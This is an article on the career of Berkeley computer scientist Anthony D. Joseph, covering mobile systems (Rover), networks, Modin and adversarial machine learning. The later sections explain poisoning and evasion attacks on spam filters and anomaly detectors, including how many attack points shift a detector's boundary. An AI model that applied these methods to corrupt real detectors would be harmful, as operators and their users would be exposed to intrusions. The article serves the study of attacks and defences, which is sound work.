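# Anthony D. Joseph: career and work in distributed systems, security and adversarial machine learning

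## Degrees, posts and collaborators

Anthony D. Joseph is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, and on computer security. Since the mid-2000s he has also worked on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that mislead learning programs and defenses against them. He studied at MIT, joined the Berkeley faculty in 1998, directed a laboratory that Intel ran alongside the university, and published a book on adversarial machine learning with three colleagues in 2019.

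### Classifiers and their errors

Much of the later work concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Experts can write the sorting rules by hand, as they did for the first systems that detected network break-ins. Nelson (2010) explains in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation that Joseph supervised, that hand-written rules often miss new kinds of intrusion. A learning program instead derives its rules from examples, called training data. For a spam filter, these are messages already sorted into good and bad. The program finds features that distinguish the two groups, such as the word "Rolex" or something in the message's envelope, and then weighs those features in each new message.

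Such a filter can make two kinds of error, which Barreno (2008) describes in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* as false negatives, where the system lets in hostile input, and false positives, where it keeps out harmless input. A single accuracy figure can hide the difference. A filter that delivers everything, for example, has no false positives but stops no spam, and one that blocks everything has the opposite fault. An attacker may want either error, because false negatives let the attacker's messages through and, as Nelson points out, enough false positives will make users lose confidence in the filter and abandon it. A filter that keeps learning from the mail it receives also takes some of its training data from whoever sends that mail.

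### MIT

Joseph received his bachelor's and master's degrees from MIT in 1988. The year comes from *Anthony Joseph*, a biography posted by CITRIS, a University of California research institute, shortly before he started at Intel. CITRIS lists both degrees as electrical engineering and computer science, while the online course platform edX lists all his degrees as computer science. The difference is minor because MIT teaches the two subjects in one department.

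Joseph completed his doctorate in 1997, after changing research groups. In 1989–90 he was a graduate student in William Weihl's Large Scale Parallel Software Group, which had started in autumn 1989 and worked on programming machines with very large numbers of processors. According to the *MIT Laboratory for Computer Science Progress Report* (Dertouzos, 1990), he worked there on the problem of computer failures. Computers at the time failed every few weeks or months, so a machine a hundred times as large would fail every few hours or days, and a long calculation might never finish.

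Programs usually recover from failures by restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of their state. Pessimistic methods make processes wait while the system records what it needs, so that one failure does not force the others back to earlier states, but this slows normal running. Optimistic methods record in the background, which adds little overhead until something fails, but then many processes may have to return to earlier states together. Joseph tried to avoid this trade-off by using the programmer's knowledge of the particular application. For example, some numerical algorithms refine an answer repeatedly, and their processes can tolerate slightly out-of-date values from neighbouring processes. In those algorithms, a failed process can restart from its own last checkpoint without coordinating with the others.

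According to Dertouzos, this did significantly better than the other methods in simulation. However, someone has to write the recovery code for each application. The group had found the extra work quite small, though it had tried only a few applications by then.

Two years later Joseph, Weihl, Brewer and five others published *PRELUDE*, a short paper on the group's programming system. The system let a programmer write a parallel program without targeting a particular machine, then add notes on how to spread the work over a real one. The notes affected the program's speed but not its results, so the programmer could change them freely when moving the program to new hardware.

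He finished his thesis under a different supervisor, M. Frans Kaashoek. In the acknowledgments to Joseph (1997), *Mobile Computing with the Rover Toolkit*, he thanks the MIT computer scientist John Guttag for guidance "when I was changing research groups" and during his job search. He does not say why he changed groups. The thesis presents Rover, a set of software tools for writing applications for portable computers with poor connections. He submitted it on 26 November 1997, but MIT's library files it under the following year, as Joseph (1998), *Mobile computing with the Rover Toolkit*, so both dates are in use.

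Joseph kept the same approach after changing groups. In both projects, he gives the application part of a job that designers usually leave to the underlying system. The application helps recover from crashes in the first project and cope with a bad connection in the second.

### Berkeley

Joseph joined the Berkeley faculty in 1998 and became Chancellor's Associate Professor in 2007, according to his old CITRIS biography. He has since been promoted. An edX course page called him a professor in 2016, and by 2019 he was a Chancellor's Professor, the title he uses in the front matter of Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

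His honours include the Diane McEntyre Award for Excellence in Teaching and a CAREER award, which the US National Science Foundation gives to faculty early in their careers. He also received an Okawa Foundation grant for research in telecommunications and information processing, and a faculty development award from IBM. CITRIS gives no years for any of these, but it does date his professional service. He was programme co-chair of MobiCom, a leading conference on mobile networking, in 2003, and general chair of a workshop on mobile computing in 2006. The first papers on the security of machine learning that Barreno lists with Joseph as co-author also date from 2006. Joseph was therefore already established in mobile networking, and still active in it, when he began working on the security of machine learning.

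Joseph has advised at least three doctoral students. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Anthony Douglas Joseph* lists two, Almudena Konrad (2003) and Ben Zhao (2004), who both wrote networking papers with him. It omits Blaine Nelson, who finished in 2010 and names Joseph as adviser and committee chair.

### Intel Research Berkeley

Intel had supported Joseph since his student days, with a graduate fellowship and grants to the Rover project, and he later ran one of its laboratories. The company had started a group of small university laboratories, known as "lablets", in 2001. According to *Death of Intel Labs and what it means* (Welsh, 2011), full-time Intel researchers worked alongside professors and students, and Intel and the university owned the results jointly. The laboratories stayed outside Intel's corporate network so that students could come and go without restrictions on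 what they produced. The Berkeley laboratory became known early on for its work on wireless sensor networks.

Joseph became director of the laboratory in June of a year between 2007 and 2010, probably 2008 or later. CITRIS announced only that "Starting in June, he will be the director", with no year. The same text mentions the chair he had held "since 2007", which rules out an earlier date, and few people would write "since 2007" during 2007 itself. June 2010 is the latest possibility because the laboratory was closing by the following spring. He kept his professorship throughout, and an undated biography from the Open Technology Fund, which pays for work on internet freedom, lists both titles.

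In January 2011 Intel promised $100 million over five years for research centres inside universities, each typically with four Intel staff. The University of Washington's *Intel Spreads Its University Research Bets* (2011), which relays a New York Times report, presents this as a move away from the three lablets. By April Intel had announced that it would close the lablets and had told their researchers in Berkeley, Seattle and Pittsburgh to find new jobs. Some of the researchers went to the new centres.

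Nobody outside Intel seems to have known exactly why it closed the laboratories. Welsh, who had spent a year at the Berkeley laboratory before joining Harvard in 2003, found no reason in the press release. He suspected cost, since the laboratories were expensive and Intel's product groups used very little of their work. A comment under his post offered a compatible explanation, that the closure was political and the laboratories had gone for years without support at the top of the company.

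Berkeley got one of the new centres, for secure computing, but Joseph did not lead it. Lopez (2011), in *Intel Labs*, names the Berkeley professor David Wagner as director and John Manferdelli of Intel as co-principal investigator. Joseph's directorship therefore ended in 2011 at the latest. The laboratory is also known as Intel Labs Berkeley, because before the closure Intel renamed its research division and absorbed it into a larger organisation called Intel Labs.

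### Databricks, edX and MIT again

Joseph's next role outside the department was technical adviser to Databricks, which sells services built on Apache Spark, free software for spreading the analysis of large data sets over many computers. In June 2015 he and Ameet Talwalkar, a UCLA computer scientist who also advised the company, announced two free courses on edX. The first introduced data analysis with Spark. The second, which opened on 29 June, taught the statistics and algorithms behind large-scale machine learning.

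Talwalkar and Joseph (2015), in *Databricks Launches MOOC*, reported more than 80,000 enrolments by 28 May, before either course had begun. Enrolment was free, and fewer than 1,000 people had signed up for the paid certificate, which is probably a better guide to how many meant to finish. Still, 80,000 is far more people than Joseph could ever have taught in his Berkeley classes. He continued to teach online, and a year later edX listed him as the instructor of a Spark course, with Talwalkar as course adviser. Joseph was then also co-leading DETERlab, a testbed for security experiments.

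MIT lists him as a scholar in its Martin Luther King programme, which brings visiting academics to the institute, but gives no year for his visit. Its profile lists genomics first among his research interests, though the older biographies don't mention it.

The best evidence for Joseph's position in 2026 is *Anthony Joseph*, an undated directory listing from CITRIS, the institute that posted the old biography. It lists him as Chancellor's Professor in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. The entry beside his lists his colleague Joseph Hellerstein as professor emeritus, so the directory appears to record retirements, and it does not show Anthony Joseph as retired.

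### Collaborators

Joseph had already written on other subjects with two of the five people most important to the work on learning and security. He and Ling Huang co-wrote papers in 2002 and 2004 about overlay networks, which programs build on top of the internet. He and J. D. Tygar, a Berkeley professor of computer security, co-wrote a March 2004 article about the DETER project. MIT lists all three publications.

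Joseph and Tygar each advised one of two doctoral students, Marco Barreno and Blaine Nelson, and served on the other student's committee. Barreno, a Dartmouth graduate, finished under Tygar in May 2008. Nelson finished under Joseph in November 2010, with Peter Bartlett and Terry Speed also on his committee. Barreno calls Nelson an instrumental partner in developing the concepts and results, and Nelson credits Barreno and Benjamin Rubinstein with critical contributions. Rubinstein joined a little later, and Barreno thanks him for help with the later stages of the research.

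Both dissertations contain a chapter on attacks against the same spam filter, SpamBayes, and both draw on the same joint papers. They report the same set of experiments, so the second dissertation should not count as independent confirmation of the first.

After Berkeley, Nelson worked at the universities of Tübingen and Potsdam. By 2019 he was a software engineer on Google's Counter-Abuse Technology team, a job close to the subject of his dissertation. Rubinstein worked in the research arms of Microsoft, Google, Yahoo! and IBM, and at Intel Labs Berkeley, which Joseph had directed. By 2019 he was an associate professor at the University of Melbourne. Tygar was still at Berkeley when the book came out, with appointments in computer science and the School of Information.

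### The 2019 book

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar, was published in February 2019 and has 338 pages. Cambridge University Press (2019) markets it as a complete introduction and prints praise from two researchers. One of them, Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari, is not a detached reviewer, since he appears in the book's acknowledgments and organised a workshop with three of the four authors. The book largely consolidates earlier work. Its chapters on SpamBayes, on a detector of unusual network traffic and on evading classifiers share their titles with three chapters of Nelson's dissertation from nine years earlier. Joseph and colleagues add a full chapter on shifting the boundary of a simple anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Another new chapter, on privacy, covers how to publish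 a trained classifier without exposing the people whose records were used to train it.

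## Mobile, distributed and data systems he built

Joseph's MIT thesis is about computers that keep losing their connection. In the mid-1990s, laptop users away from the office relied on modems or cellular links, which were slow, expensive and sometimes unavailable. Programs written for office networks treated a lost connection as a major failure. Joseph points out that laptops lose their connection constantly, and that users sometimes disconnect on purpose to save money or battery power. Laptops also break and get stolen, so he wanted the master copy of any data to stay on a server.

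Programmers already had two ways to cope with unreliable connections. They could write special networking code for a single application, which other applications could rarely reuse, or they could let the operating system hide the problem. Coda, a file system from Carnegie Mellon University, took the second approach by keeping copies of files on the laptop and passing on changes later. Existing programs ran on Coda unchanged, but a file system has little information about what those programs are doing. Joseph built Rover as a library between the application and the operating system. Any application could use it, and it reported the state of the connection to the application.

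### How Rover works

Rover combines relocatable dynamic objects with queued remote procedure calls. A relocatable dynamic object packages data with the code that works on it and can run on either the laptop or the server. A remote procedure call is a request for another computer to run some code. The calling program usually waits for the answer, but Rover queues the request and lets the program carry on. MIT's web page for the project, *Rover Mobile Application Toolkit*, lists papers on the design from December 1995 onwards that Joseph wrote with Kaashoek, Joshua Tauber and others.

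A calendar program using Rover would start by importing the calendar object. Rover looks in a cache on the laptop's disk and, if the object isn't there, queues a request to the server. The program immediately gets a "promise", a placeholder that Rover fills in when the object arrives. Applications are supposed to import whatever the user will probably need before the laptop disconnects. For example, Rover's mail reader fetches the inbox and recently visited folders when it starts.

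When the user changes an appointment offline, Rover applies the change to a second copy of the object, marked as tentative, and keeps the original as the last version the server approved. It also logs the operation, such as moving a meeting to a later time, and queues a call to perform it on the server. The calendar shows tentative appointments in a different colour, so the user knows the server may not approve them.

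Rover writes each call to disk before sending it, so the call survives a crash or a flat battery, but not the theft of the laptop. When the connection returns, a scheduler sends the waiting calls, grouping those for the same server into one compressed batch. Rover resends a call if no reply comes, and an identifier on each call lets the server recognise duplicates. The user can switch the laptop off while the server works and collect the answer later.

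At the server, the application's code checks whether the object has changed since the laptop received its copy. If it hasn't, the server applies the operation. Otherwise, the code determines whether the two changes conflict, and applies the operation, modifies it or rejects it. The server sends back a new copy of the object or the operations the laptop missed. Rover updates the approved copy and reapplies any tentative operations still waiting.

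### Why Rover logs operations

Joseph uses a shared calendar to show why a file system has difficulty reconciling changes made on different machines. The calendar contains a meeting at 1:45pm on 30 March. A disconnected laptop adds an appointment at noon on 1 May, while someone in the office moves the March meeting to 3:45pm. When the laptop reconnects, the file system finds two different versions of the file. The May appointment is in only one version, so the file system cannot tell whether the laptop added it or the office deleted it. Coda let programmers supply their own code for resolving conflicts, but that code worked from the same two files and could not tell either.

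Rover's server receives the operations instead. Adding one appointment and moving another affect different entries, so the server can apply both. A program could tell an addition from a deletion by comparing both copies with the last version the two sides shared, so the calendar example alone doesn't prove that a log is necessary.

Joseph's other example, a bank account, is stronger. If an account holds $100 and two disconnected users change it to $80 and $150, neither is the right final balance. If the log instead contains a debit of $20 and a credit of $50, the server can apply them in either order and get $130.

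Rover provides the logs, but the application's programmer must define what counts as a conflict. If the server rejects one operation in a batch, it may also have to reject later ones that depended on it, so a user may come back online to a long list of problems.

### Measurements

Joseph tested Rover on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro server and IBM ThinkPad laptops with 133 MHz Pentium processors. He used six kinds of connection, from office Ethernet to a cellular phone link. The table gives times in milliseconds for calls that do no work, which isolates Rover's own overhead. The plain exchange sends two bytes and receives two, without using Rover. The time for a single call is a range because it depends on whether Rover's compression was on.

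| Connection | Plain exchange | Single queued call | First call in a batch of 50 | Each later call in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet, 10 Mbit/s | 2.4 | 39–51 | 65 | 3.6 |
| WaveLAN wireless, 2 Mbit/s | 12 | 49–61 | 71 | 3.6 |
| ISDN, 128 kbit/s | 69 | 110 | 230 | 3.4 |
| ISDN, 64 kbit/s | 73 | 120–140 | 250 | 3.3 |
| Modem, 28.8 kbit/s | 310 | 460–490 | 660 | 16 |
| Cellular, 9.6 kbit/s | 620 | 610–640 | 1,500 | 18 |

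On Ethernet, a queued call in Rover took at least 16 times as long as the plain exchange, which made Rover a poor choice for fast, reliable networks. Most of the extra time went on writing logs to disk, which took about 35 milliseconds across the two machines. On the cellular link, the kind of connection Rover was meant for, that delay was indistinguishable from the network's ordinary variation.

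Batching helped most on slow links. Fifty separate calls over the cellular link would take about half a minute, based on the measured time for one call. In a batch they took about two and a half seconds, although the first answer arrived later than it would have for a single call. Fifty calls at once is a realistic load, since the mail reader fetches 48 objects to build its screen.

Empty calls compress unusually well because they consist almost entirely of repetitive headers. Compression shrank a batch of them from around 5,000 bytes to about 500, but made a single call slightly larger. For real applications, Joseph reports that batching and compression together cut running times by a factor of two to four.

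He also timed whole applications. Users of the Rover mail reader and address book finished a set of common tasks 16% faster on the wireless network, and up to 82% faster on the cellular link, than with the original programs. Those programs ran on a distant machine and sent their screens to the laptop, so every click had to cross the network. He left out the time needed to start each program and load its data, reasoning that people would do this over a fast connection beforehand. The figures are fair for that pattern of use, but they would be worse for someone who started work on a slow link. He didn't test Rover against Eudora, a commercial mail program that he describes as efficient over slow connections.

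Unmodified programs gained less. The web browser Netscape could use Rover through a proxy, a go-between that fetched each page and its images over one connection. Loading ten pages this way was up to 31% faster on slow links, though Joseph's conclusion gives only 12%. It was slower on the three fastest networks because each request passed through an extra machine.

One Rover experiment tested crash recovery with help from the application, a subject of his earlier work at MIT. Programmers could mark variables on the server as stable, which made the server log every change to them. A program searching 328 files took about 10 seconds with or without this protection, if the server wrote the log in the background. Joseph then crashed the server three-quarters of the way through the search. The unprotected search had to start again and took 19.4 seconds in total, while the protected one resumed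 and took 11.7. Writing each change to disk immediately gave more protection but slowed the search to 14.9 seconds even without a crash.

Converting the existing mail and calendar programs required changing about 10% of their code. In a 1997 journal paper, Joseph, Tauber and Kaashoek wrote that the work took as little as three weeks for some applications and several person-months for others.

### Limits of the prototype

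Joseph calls the software a prototype and lists its limitations. It sent messages unencrypted and handled errors incompletely. Programs on the same laptop couldn't share tentative changes. The design didn't let two laptops exchange data directly. The proxies for web pages, news and files were read-only, so users of unmodified programs couldn't save changes through them.

Security was probably the most serious gap, because Rover moved code as well as data, so servers and laptops ran code sent by each other. Rover ran this code in an interpreter with the dangerous functions removed, and it attached protected information about the user's identity. Joseph considered these measures adequate for particular applications among known users, and left the general problem of hostile code to other researchers.

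### Networks and a testbed at Berkeley

Several of Joseph's Berkeley projects dealt with unreliable networks at a lower level. He worked on simulating wireless links with Ben Zhao, Reiner Ludwig and his student Almudena Konrad. Engineers test network software in simulation, and the results are reliable only if the simulated errors are realistic. Real wireless links tend to fail in bursts, and their behaviour changes over time, which simple models miss. The group's method divides a recording of a real link into stretches where the errors behave consistently, then describes the stretches with Markov models, in which the chance of each next event depends only on the current state. MIT lists the group's 2003 paper as a best-paper winner.

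Tapestry, which Joseph published with Zhao, Ling Huang, John Kubiatowicz and others in 2004, is an overlay network that finds machines and data without a central directory. Every machine and every stored item has an identifier made of digits. To reach 42AD, a message goes first to a machine whose identifier starts with 4, then to one starting with 42, then 42A, and so on. Each machine needs to store addresses for only a small selection of the others, and the number of steps grows slowly with the size of the network. With 16 possible digits, about 65,000 machines need roughly four steps.

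However, a machine with the right next digit may be on another continent, so a message can cross the world several times before reaching a nearby destination. Brocade, a 2002 design from several of the same people, adds a second overlay of well-connected machines. A message for a distant network goes to one of these machines, crosses the long distance once and then travels locally to its destination.

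The DETER project gave researchers a shared set of real computers, cut off from the internet, on which they could run an attack, test a defence and repeat the experiment. Researchers can't study a computer worm or a flood of hostile traffic by releasing it on the internet, because it would hit other people's machines. A small laboratory network is safe but may not show how an attack spreads. Joseph and Tygar co-wrote the 2004 article about DETER, and Joseph was still helping to lead the testbed in 2016.

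### Dataframes and medical data

Joseph's later systems work moved from networks to large data sets. Many data analysts use pandas, a free library for the Python programming language that holds data in tables called dataframes. It works well on small tables but slows down or fails on large ones. *Towards Scalable Dataframe Systems* (2020), which Joseph wrote with Petersohn, Macke and seven others, explains that pandas uses one processor core for most operations and finishes each step before starting the next. The intermediate tables can then outgrow the computer's memory.

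Their replacement, Modin, lets analysts keep their existing code and change only the line that loads the library. Pandas has more than 200 operations, many of them redundant, so Modin translates them into a much smaller set and speeds those up. It splits a table into groups of rows, groups of columns or rectangular blocks, depending on the operation, and works on the pieces in parallel. For example, to swap a table's rows and columns, it swaps them within each block and then updates its record of where the blocks belong, so no data has to move between blocks.

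Petersohn and colleagues compared Modin with pandas on New York taxi records, which they copied repeatedly to make tables of up to 250 GB and 1.6 billion rows. Modin was about 12 times as fast at checking every cell for missing values and up to 30 times as fast at counting rows. Counting rows by number of passengers took 18.5 seconds in Modin and 359 in pandas. Pandas could not swap the rows and columns of even the smallest table, which was 20 GB, within two hours.

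The test machine had 128 cores and nearly 2 TB of memory, and pandas used one core. A speedup of 12 to 30 times is well below what the extra hardware could give in theory, and an eight-core laptop should give a much smaller one. Modin's ability to finish jobs that pandas couldn't may matter more. Modin was also incomplete. The paper puts its coverage of the main pandas operations at over 85% in one place and at about 150 out of more than 200 in another.

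A 2021 follow-up took up the first paper's idea that a system could compute in the background while an analyst thinks between steps. dblp's list of Joseph's publications also includes a 2018 paper with medical researchers on classifying electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The team trained one model on several diagnoses at once instead of a separate model for each. Genomics was one of the Modin group's reasons for supporting tables with billions of columns as well as billions of rows.

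### The 2017 Berkeley paper on AI

Joseph and 13 other Berkeley researchers co-wrote *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017). The paper sets out nine research directions for the computer systems on which AI runs, several of them concerning security and robustness, and reports no experiments. It also uses genomics as an example, citing a forecast that processing the output of all the world's genome sequencers by 2025 would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing throughput.

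Stoica and colleagues distinguish attacks on an AI system's decisions from attempts to steal its training data or the model itself. An attacker can corrupt decisions through evasion, which means altering an input so that the system misjudges it. For example, small changes to a stop sign could make a self-driving car read it as a yield sign while people still see a stop sign. Stoica and colleagues wrote that no effective protection against evasion existed at the time. An attacker can also corrupt decisions by poisoning the training data, for instance by adding examples with false labels. Systems that retrain regularly on data from untrustworthy sources are especially vulnerable, and the researchers expected the danger to grow as more systems learned continually.

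Their proposed defence against poisoning relies on recording which source supplied each piece of data, so that operators can later remove a fraudulent source and recompute what the model learned without it. They list detecting such sources as an open problem, and the defence helps only after someone has identified one.

They suggest that a system given inputs unlike anything in its training should detect its own uncertainty and do something safe. A car might slow down and stop, and other systems might give no answer or hand the decision to a person. On confidentiality, they describe banks that want to detect fraud together without showing one another their customers' data. One option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even a compromised operating system cannot read. Another is to add noise to a model's answers, which protects individuals but makes the answers somewhat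 less accurate.

The paper has 14 authors, so readers can't tell from it which of these views came from Joseph. But the warning about systems that retrain on untrusted data matches a problem he had worked on for about a decade, beginning with spam filters.

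## His route into adversarial machine learning, and its theory

Nelson's dissertation contains the fullest account of how the Berkeley work on attacks began. Nelson had first used machine learning to find landmines, in a project at Duke University, without considering that the mines' makers might redesign them to avoid detection. At Berkeley he turned to email viruses, and around 2005 he designed a detector for them with Joseph, Karl Chen, Steve Martin and Anil Sewani. Antivirus companies at the time wrote a signature for each new virus by hand, which left computers unprotected for hours or days while the virus spread. The group wanted a program that could learn to spot viruses nobody had catalogued yet.

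### From virus detection to attacks on learning

The detector monitored the mail leaving a network, because the mail an infected computer sends is very different from its owner's. Its first stage learned from normal mail only and flagged anything unusual. On its own, this stage wrongly flagged 16% to 19% of legitimate messages. A second stage compared the flagged messages with the user's own habits and with known viruses. With both stages, false positives fell to 1% or less, and the detector missed 2% to 4% of the viral messages.

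Nelson criticizes this design. He and his colleagues had hoped that two stages would be harder to evade than one, but a virus only needed to evade one of them. They had also never considered that an attacker might contaminate the training data. He writes that this oversight led to his first project on adversarial learning, a mathematical model of contamination in his master's thesis of December 2005. He and Joseph published a workshop paper on the model in 2006.

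In March 2006, Joseph, Tygar and three co-authors published a broader treatment, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson et al.). It examined how an attacker could exploit learning systems in general and what might stop such attacks.

Nelson was describing his own path, and Joseph's reasons are less clear. Joseph worked on the virus detector and co-wrote the first papers, so the detector was probably his way in too. Another possible route was his research on networks. In 2006 and 2007 he and Ling Huang published papers, including *In-Network PCA and Anomaly Detection*, on finding unusual traffic across a large network without sending every measurement to one place. The papers used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in data, and the security group later attacked a traffic detector built on the same method. Nelson's history doesn't mention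 those papers, so the link is an inference from the shared subject.

Barreno's stated motive was more general. He wanted to know how well machine learning would hold up against criminals, who were becoming better organised just as it was becoming an ordinary tool for building software. He thanks Joseph for close collaboration and lists two joint papers from 2006, one of which has Joseph but not Tygar as an author, so Joseph didn't simply join a project of Tygar's. Joseph and Tygar had already written about the DETER testbed together, which may be how this collaboration began.

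The National Science Foundation and a research agency of the Department of Homeland Security supported the 2006 paper. Later funding came through DETERlab and TRUST, a security research programme backed by the foundation, the Air Force and companies including Intel and Microsoft. By 2010 the work was called the SecML project, and Tygar described it in an invited talk that year.

### Earlier work

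Other researchers had already shown that attackers could mislead learning systems, as Barreno and colleagues acknowledge. The earliest theory they knew of came from Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who studied malicious errors in training data. Kearns and Li proved that a learner can in general keep its error rate below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples, or about 9% for an error rate of 10%.

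In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game that penalizes the spammer for each feature of a message he changes. They found the filter's best strategy when each side knows everything about the other. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed how an attacker could reverse-engineer a simple filter by sending it test messages. They also attacked spam filters by adding innocent words to spam. Each study dealt with a particular kind of attack, and none offered a general way to compare attacks.

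### The 2006 taxonomy

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates poisoning attacks, which they call causative, from exploratory attacks, which probe or evade a trained classifier without altering its training. The second, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs accepted, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

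Their running example was a program that learns to detect intrusions into a computer network. They used "attack" only for an attack on the learning program, and "intrusion" for a break-in to the computers it protects. The table gives one example for each combination of the first two axes.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Mistrain the detector so that it stops flagging a known type of break-in | Mistrain the detector so that it rejects many legitimate web connections, until the administrator turns it off |
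| Exploratory | Probe the finished detector to find an intrusion that it misses | Send intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, so that the system blocks that machine |

The example in the bottom right comes from the group's 2010 paper. In 2006 the group described that kind of attack only in general terms, as a search for inputs that the detector gets wrong.

The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted to indiscriminate attacks. A targeted attacker may need to get a particular intrusion past the detector, while an indiscriminate one will accept any intrusion that works. This matters for defence because a small shift in the detector's boundary can easily spoil an attack that depends on a single input.

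For that reason, one defence they proposed was to place the boundary partly at random. They also suggested regularization, a standard technique that penalises complicated rules and so gives an attacker fewer quirks to exploit. To detect poisoning, an operator could test the retrained detector on a set of known intrusions and see whether it had started to miss them. A sudden cluster of inputs near the boundary might reveal someone probing it. The operator could also feed the attacker false information, for instance by pretending that the detector would miss a certain intrusion and then watching for anyone who tried it.

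Barreno and colleagues called this part of the paper speculative and tested none of it. They expected randomness to make the detector less accurate in normal use, and a detector that relied less on new data to adapt more slowly. By 2010 they thought that randomising a classifier's answers would suit only a few situations.

### The 2010 and 2011 extensions

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues turned the taxonomy into a game in the journal version, *The security of machine learning* (2010). The defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses how to produce the inputs that the trained classifier will face and, in a poisoning attack, how to shape the training data. The algorithm trains, the classifier sorts the new inputs, and both sides are scored on its mistakes. The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two axes determine which mistakes matter.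 In a targeted integrity attack, for example, the defender loses most when one particular harmful input gets through.

The Berkeley game lets the attacker respond to the classifier after it has trained, which is harder on the defender than Dalvi's game, where the filter anticipates the spammer's best move and corrects for it. Barreno and colleagues didn't work out the best strategy for either side, and used the game mainly to describe and compare published attacks. They found hardly any exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system, and suspected that someone who wanted to shut a system down without touching its training would have easier ways to do it.

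They also considered a repeated game in which the defender runs several classifiers and gives more weight to those that have done well. Some weighting methods guarantee that, over many rounds, the combination does almost as well as the best single classifier. This helps only if at least one classifier withstands the attack.

Ling Huang, Joseph and colleagues extended the taxonomy again in 2011, in a paper with the same title as the later book. They added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses a classifier's answers to learn about the people whose data trained it. They also distinguished between attackers who add training data and attackers who alter it. A spammer can write any message he likes but can get only a limited number into the training set. Someone attacking a traffic monitor can't add measurements, because each covers a fixed period, but he can alter many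 of them slightly by sending extra traffic.

In the 2011 paper, the group advised designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They cited Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on unrealistic secrecy. The group had adopted this assumption as standard practice in 2006, and in 2011 they considered in more detail what else an attacker might know. They thought that designers could often keep training data private, but that attackers might guess the features, because many systems use the same ones. They also warned against assuming that an attacker knows everything, because this can make the prospects for defence look worse than they are.

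### How much data a poisoning attack needs

The 2006 paper includes one mathematical result, which grew out of Nelson's master's thesis. It concerns an anomaly detector simple enough to analyse exactly. The detector calculates the mean of its past data, draws a sphere of fixed radius R around it, and accepts anything inside as normal. It discards the points it rejects. It adds every accepted point permanently to its training data and recalculates the mean.

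Suppose an attacker wants to send an intrusion that lies outside the sphere. He can first send points at the edge of the sphere, on the side nearest the intrusion. The detector accepts them, and each one moves the mean a little closer to the intrusion, until the sphere covers it. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state, and that he supplies all the new data once the attack begins.

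Even so, his progress slows. If the detector starts with N points, the first attack point moves the mean by R/(N + 1), the next by R/(N + 2), and so on, because the growing mass of old data holds the mean in place. The total distance therefore grows only as the logarithm of the number of attack points. To move the sphere by D radii, the attacker needs at least M points, where

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

and e is about 2.718. With 1,000 initial points, it takes about 1,718 attack points to move the sphere one radius and about 6,389 to move it two.

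Those figures are for a detector that recalculates its mean after every point. If it retrains less often, the attacker needs more points, because he can't take advantage of each small shift before placing the next point. Nelson's formula gives about 2,160 points to move the mean one radius with four retrainings, and 3,000 with two. Nelson compares the problem to stacking blocks so that they extend as far as possible over an edge.

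Much of the protection comes from data collected before the attack. Barreno and colleagues also analysed a detector with no earlier data and found that a single attack point could move the sphere a full radius.

The bound grows exponentially with distance, but only in proportion to the amount of earlier data, so hiding an intrusion just outside the sphere still takes fairly little effort. Nelson also acknowledges that the long memory makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic as data accumulate.

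### The objection to unlimited memory

Kloft and Laskov (2010) started from this result in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*. They argued that nobody would run such a detector with unlimited memory, because normal traffic changes and the detector has to keep up. They re-proved the 2006 bound and then analysed a detector that keeps a fixed number of points, n, and drops an old one whenever it accepts a new one.

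This detector loses the exponential protection. If it removes old points at random, i attack points move the sphere by an average of i/n radii. The table compares the two formulas for a detector that starts with 1,000 points.

| Distance to move | Attack points, unlimited memory | Attack points, window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
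| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping whichever old point was closest to the new one, which they expected to be harder to exploit. In simulations the attacker still made steady progress, and did so faster when the data had more features.

The top row of the table is probably the most relevant in practice. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of real attack on web servers against normal traffic from a German research institute, and all lay within about 0.18 radii of the sphere's edge. At that distance, unlimited memory would hardly have helped. Their poisoning attack succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the original data, although practical compromises made it only about half as efficient as the theory allowed.

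They were more optimistic about an attacker who controls only part of the incoming data. If his share is ν, he can move the sphere by no more than ν/(1 − ν) radii on average, however long he continues. He would need half of all the traffic to move it one radius. For the 20 web attacks he would need between 5% and 15%, which could be a lot of traffic on a busy site. In one simulation, the predicted threshold was 15.2%, and the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. This limit holds only if normal traffic stays centred where it began, so it doesn't fully answer their objection about changing traffic.

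The Berkeley group accepted the criticism. Nelson calls his model's retraining policy unrealistic and thanks Kloft, who was at Berkeley by then, for his feedback. Huang, Joseph and colleagues wrote in 2011 that how to retrain securely was still an open question. The simple detector remained useful for teaching, and Joseph, Nelson and colleagues used it in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* to open the chapters on poisoning in their 2019 book.

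### Evading a finished classifier

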